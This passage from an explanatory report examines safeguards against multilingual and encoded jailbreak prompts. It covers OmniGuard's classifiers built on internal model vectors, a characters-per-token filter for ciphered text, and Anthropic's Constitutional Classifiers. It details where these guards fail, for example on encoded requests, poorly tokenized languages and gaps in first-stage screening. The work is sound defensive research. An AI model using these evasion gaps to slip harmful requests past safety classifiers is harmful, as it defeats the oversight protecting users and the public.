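The subtraction is necessary because some layers give all sentences similar vectors. Suppose that in one layer, translations have an average similarity of 0.95 and unrelated sentences 0.93, so U is only 0.02. In another layer, the averages are 0.70 and 0.20, so U is 0.50. The second layer groups sentences by meaning much better, even though its translations are less similar.

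In Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, U, averaged over 53 natural languages, was highest at layer 57 of 81. U was much lower for 20 encodings of English, so the model represented the meaning of the encoded text less well.

Training the classifier then took three steps:

1. The researchers translated 2,800 English examples, half harmful and half harmless, into 28 other languages and eight encodings.
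2. They ran each example through Llama and averaged its token vectors at layer 57.
3. They trained a small neural network to label these averages as harmful or harmless, without changing Llama itself.

The classifier's accuracy depended on which layer it used. On four toxicity test sets, it averaged 64.4% with layer 10, 73.4% with layer 57, 68.3% with layer 75 and 59.1% with the last layer. Later layers carry less of the shared meaning, possibly because they prepare the next word of the answer.

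### More harm caught, and perhaps more false alarms

Verma and colleagues report that OmniGuard was 11.57 percentage points more accurate than the strongest competing guard in their multilingual tests. That figure is its average lead over PolyGuard across 13 test sets. But Aegis-Defensive, a guard trained only on English, has a higher average than PolyGuard in the published scores, and OmniGuard's lead over Aegis-Defensive is 5.1 points.

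The test sets also favour guards that flag many prompts. One guard in the comparison flagged almost nothing, scoring close to zero on nine sets and between 39% and 50% on the other four. The nine must therefore contain almost only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share of harmful prompts a guard catches. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Average accuracy (%) | Nine sets of harmful prompts | Four sets with harmless text too | All 13 |
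|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 91.0 | 73.4 | 85.5 |
| PolyGuard | 73.4 | 75.3 | 74.0 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 86.0 | 67.8 | 80.4 |

All of OmniGuard's advantage over PolyGuard comes from the nine test sets that contain only harmful prompts. PolyGuard scores slightly higher on each of the four sets that also include harmless ones. OmniGuard may therefore catch more harm partly because it flags more prompts of all kinds. But this may not explain the whole pattern, because the four mixed sets contain mostly abusive comments, while the other nine contain mostly harmful requests.

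A fairer comparison used a version of PolyGuard fine-tuned on the same 37 languages and encodings as OmniGuard. On languages and encodings that neither had seen, OmniGuard averaged 81.9% and PolyGuard 75.1%. But PolyGuard again did slightly better on the two sets that included harmless text. OmniGuard also benefited from a base model about ten times as large. In practice, this is an advantage of the method, because the operator already runs the large model.

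The classifier is also fast because it reuses the model's internal vectors. On one test set, it took 0.04 seconds, compared with 4.85 seconds for the fastest separate guard and 87 seconds for Llama Guard 3. The developer of a closed model could use this method, but an operator who rents the model can't, because the developer doesn't release the vectors.

### Why the model's comprehension sets the limit

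A classifier of this kind receives only the model's vectors, so it can't distinguish prompts to which the model gives the same vectors. This is a limited weakness because a model that can't understand a request usually can't give a useful answer to it either. A small guard in front of a large model, by contrast, can miss requests that the large model understands.

OmniGuard's results broadly fit this limit. Its accuracy was 88.3% in high-resource languages, 85.6% in low-resource ones and 73.1% on encoded text. It also tended to detect harm better in languages where Llama was better at telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

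Yet in some encodings the classifier detected much of the harm even though Llama did little better than guessing on the reviews. The vectors may hold information that the model doesn't use when asked a question. The classifier may instead be flagging unfamiliar text, which counts as success on a set of harmful prompts. Aegis-Defensive probably does something similar, since it scored 83.2% on encodings and only 76.3% in low-resource languages, which would be odd if it had to understand the text.

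The classifier can also miss harm that the model has probably understood. The researchers trained a version on only English examples and tested it on requests rewritten as computer code. Llama can surely read simple code, but the classifier's accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing. With fewer than five examples of the new format, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

This resembles the recalibration that used a few local examples to restore many refusals in low-resource languages. However, the harmful requests came from a collection of instructions and the harmless ones from a collection of online comments, so a few examples might have been enough to teach the classifier to tell instructions from comments.

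### Images and speech

Verma and colleagues repeated the procedure with Molmo 7B, a model that accepts images. They compared images with their captions instead of sentences with their translations, and U was highest at layer 22 of 28. They trained the classifier on 3,024 harmful pairs of images and questions and 517 harmless ones.

The classifier's average accuracy over 11 test sets was 88.3%, 20.44 points higher than VLMGuard's, an image guard trained on the same data. These sets contain only harmful inputs, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. The classifier was trained on about six harmful examples for each harmless one, so it could easily have learned to flag too much. It didn't flag everything, though, as it caught only 0.4% of a set of pictures containing encoded text. One would expect this low rate if Molmo couldn't read the encoding.

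For speech, the researchers used LLaMA-Omni 8B and turned their English training examples into synthetic recordings. The classifier averaged 93.1% over nine test sets. They found no earlier guard for harmful speech, so they compared the speech classifier with the text version of OmniGuard on the same prompts in written English.

| Accuracy in English (%) | Speech | Text |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 96.0 | 92.0 |
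| Forbidden Questions | 90.4 | 93.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 97.0 | 93.0 |
| SaladBench | 94.2 | 90.2 |
| AdvBench | 98.9 | 90.0 |
| Toxicity Jigsaw (includes harmless text) | 82.0 | 93.2 |

The speech version scored higher on four of the five harmful-only sets but 11 points lower on the set that includes harmless text. This pattern would appear if it raised more false alarms. The two versions also use different base models, so the medium may not be the cause. The tests don't measure how the classifier handles speech in other languages, where safety tests are already scarce.

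### Flagging text that looks encoded

Some inputs can't be converted or classified, because the operator doesn't know the encoding and no available model reads it. A guard can still detect that the text is unusual. Zychlinski and Kainan do this by dividing the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. Encoded English breaks into shorter tokens, so this ratio is lower. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the passage they enciphered has 4.8 characters per token in plain English and 2.1 in cipher.

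The filter flags a prompt if the average falls below a threshold, which was 2.92 for GPT-4o's tokenizer and between 2.69 and 2.81 for three others. Zychlinski and Kainan tested it on about 20,000 English prompts, each in plain form and in five encodings. It separated the plain prompts from the encoded ones with 99.1% to 99.9% accuracy, depending on the tokenizer and the encoding, and worked on texts as short as about three tokens. The filter needs no training on harmful text and adds almost no computation, because the system has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

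A filter that is highly accurate on this test can still raise many false alarms in use, because encoded prompts are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is encoded, and the filter catches 99% of those but flags 0.6% of normal prompts. Of 100,000 prompts, it would flag 99 encoded ones and about 600 normal ones. Many of the 99 would be harmless too, since programmers often paste encoded data into a chat.

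To find encoded passages inside normal text, Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking every stretch of five tokens. This creates many more chances for a false alarm, because a 200-token prompt contains 196 such stretches. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged by mistake, about 18% of harmless prompts of that length would trigger the filter. The stretches overlap, so the true share would be lower, but an operator would still need a stricter threshold for short stretches than for whole prompts.

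### Ordinary languages that look encoded

Ordinary text in many languages also breaks into short tokens. When Zychlinski and Kainan added Arabic and Chinese, the filter became much worse at telling normal text from encoded text. They give no false-alarm rates for individual languages and tested no others.

The proposed fix uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which was trained mostly on English and splits many characters in other scripts into bytes. Decoding each token separately turns every fragment into at least one placeholder character, so the result is longer than the original. A Chinese phrase of three characters, for example, takes six tokens and decodes to at least six characters. Text in plain Latin letters stays the same length. The system can therefore use the difference in length to detect text in another script and avoid judging it by the English threshold.

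The fix leaves two gaps. First, text in another script no longer gets a useful check for encoding. Zychlinski and Kainan deliberately excluded disguised Chinese and Arabic because they saw little evidence that such attacks work, but *SinoGlyphBench* has since shown that altered Chinese characters weaken moderation. Second, the fix doesn't help with languages in Latin letters that tokenizers handle badly, because it doesn't recognise plain Latin letters as a different script.

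A rough calculation suggests that the second gap could be serious. If the enciphered passage is typical of English, a language with equally long words would fall below GPT-4o's threshold once it needed more than 1.6 times as many tokens per word as English (4.8 / 2.92). Somide found that Bambara in Latin letters needs 1.98 times as many on a nearly identical tokenizer. Bambara would then average about 2.4 characters per token, and most ordinary Bambara prompts would look encoded.

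Longer words would raise that average, and Bambara has a few special letters that might trigger the check for other scripts. A language written only in unaccented letters wouldn't get that protection. Before using the filter, an operator should run it on ordinary text in every language users write, and set separate thresholds where necessary. Asking the user to resend a flagged message in plain text, or passing it to a decoder, would also be safer than treating the flag as proof of harm.

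### Checking the answer as well as the prompt

A disguised request may produce an answer in plain English, so a guard that checks the answer can catch the harm even if it can't interpret the prompt. In the Qwen Team's comparison, guards also lost less accuracy across languages when classifying answers than when classifying prompts.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built around this idea. The developers write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that the system should allow and block. A language model then writes prompts and answers for each kind, and the developers translate some of these and rewrite some in the style of known attacks. They use the results to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier scores an answer while the protected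 model is writing it, so the system can stop the answer partway through.

In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computation by 23.7%. On a sample of real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Outside testers had spent more than 3,000 hours on an earlier version without finding one method that worked on all of its forbidden questions, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

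An average refusal rate can hide a problem in one language. If 1% of conversations were in Hausa and the refusal rate for those rose by 20 percentage points, the overall rate would rise by only 0.2 points. The method also depends on which translations and styles the developers include in the training data, though they can add new ones easily because a language model writes the examples.

If the protected model replies in the same cipher or low-resource language as the prompt, the classifier may not be able to read the answer either. An operator could apply the characters-per-token test to answers too, with the same risk to poorly tokenized languages. A classifier that sees only the answer may also miss harm that depends on the question, since a bare "yes" can be harmless or dangerous.

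Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) addresses that last weakness with a classifier that judges the answer together with the conversation before it. A cheap first stage screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. The system also uses linear probes on the protected model's internal vectors. Together, these changes made the system 40 times cheaper than running the new classifier on everything, with a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. But the first stage also needs broad coverage, because if it gives a low score to a harmful exchange in a language it handles poorly, the exchange never reaches the more capable classifier.
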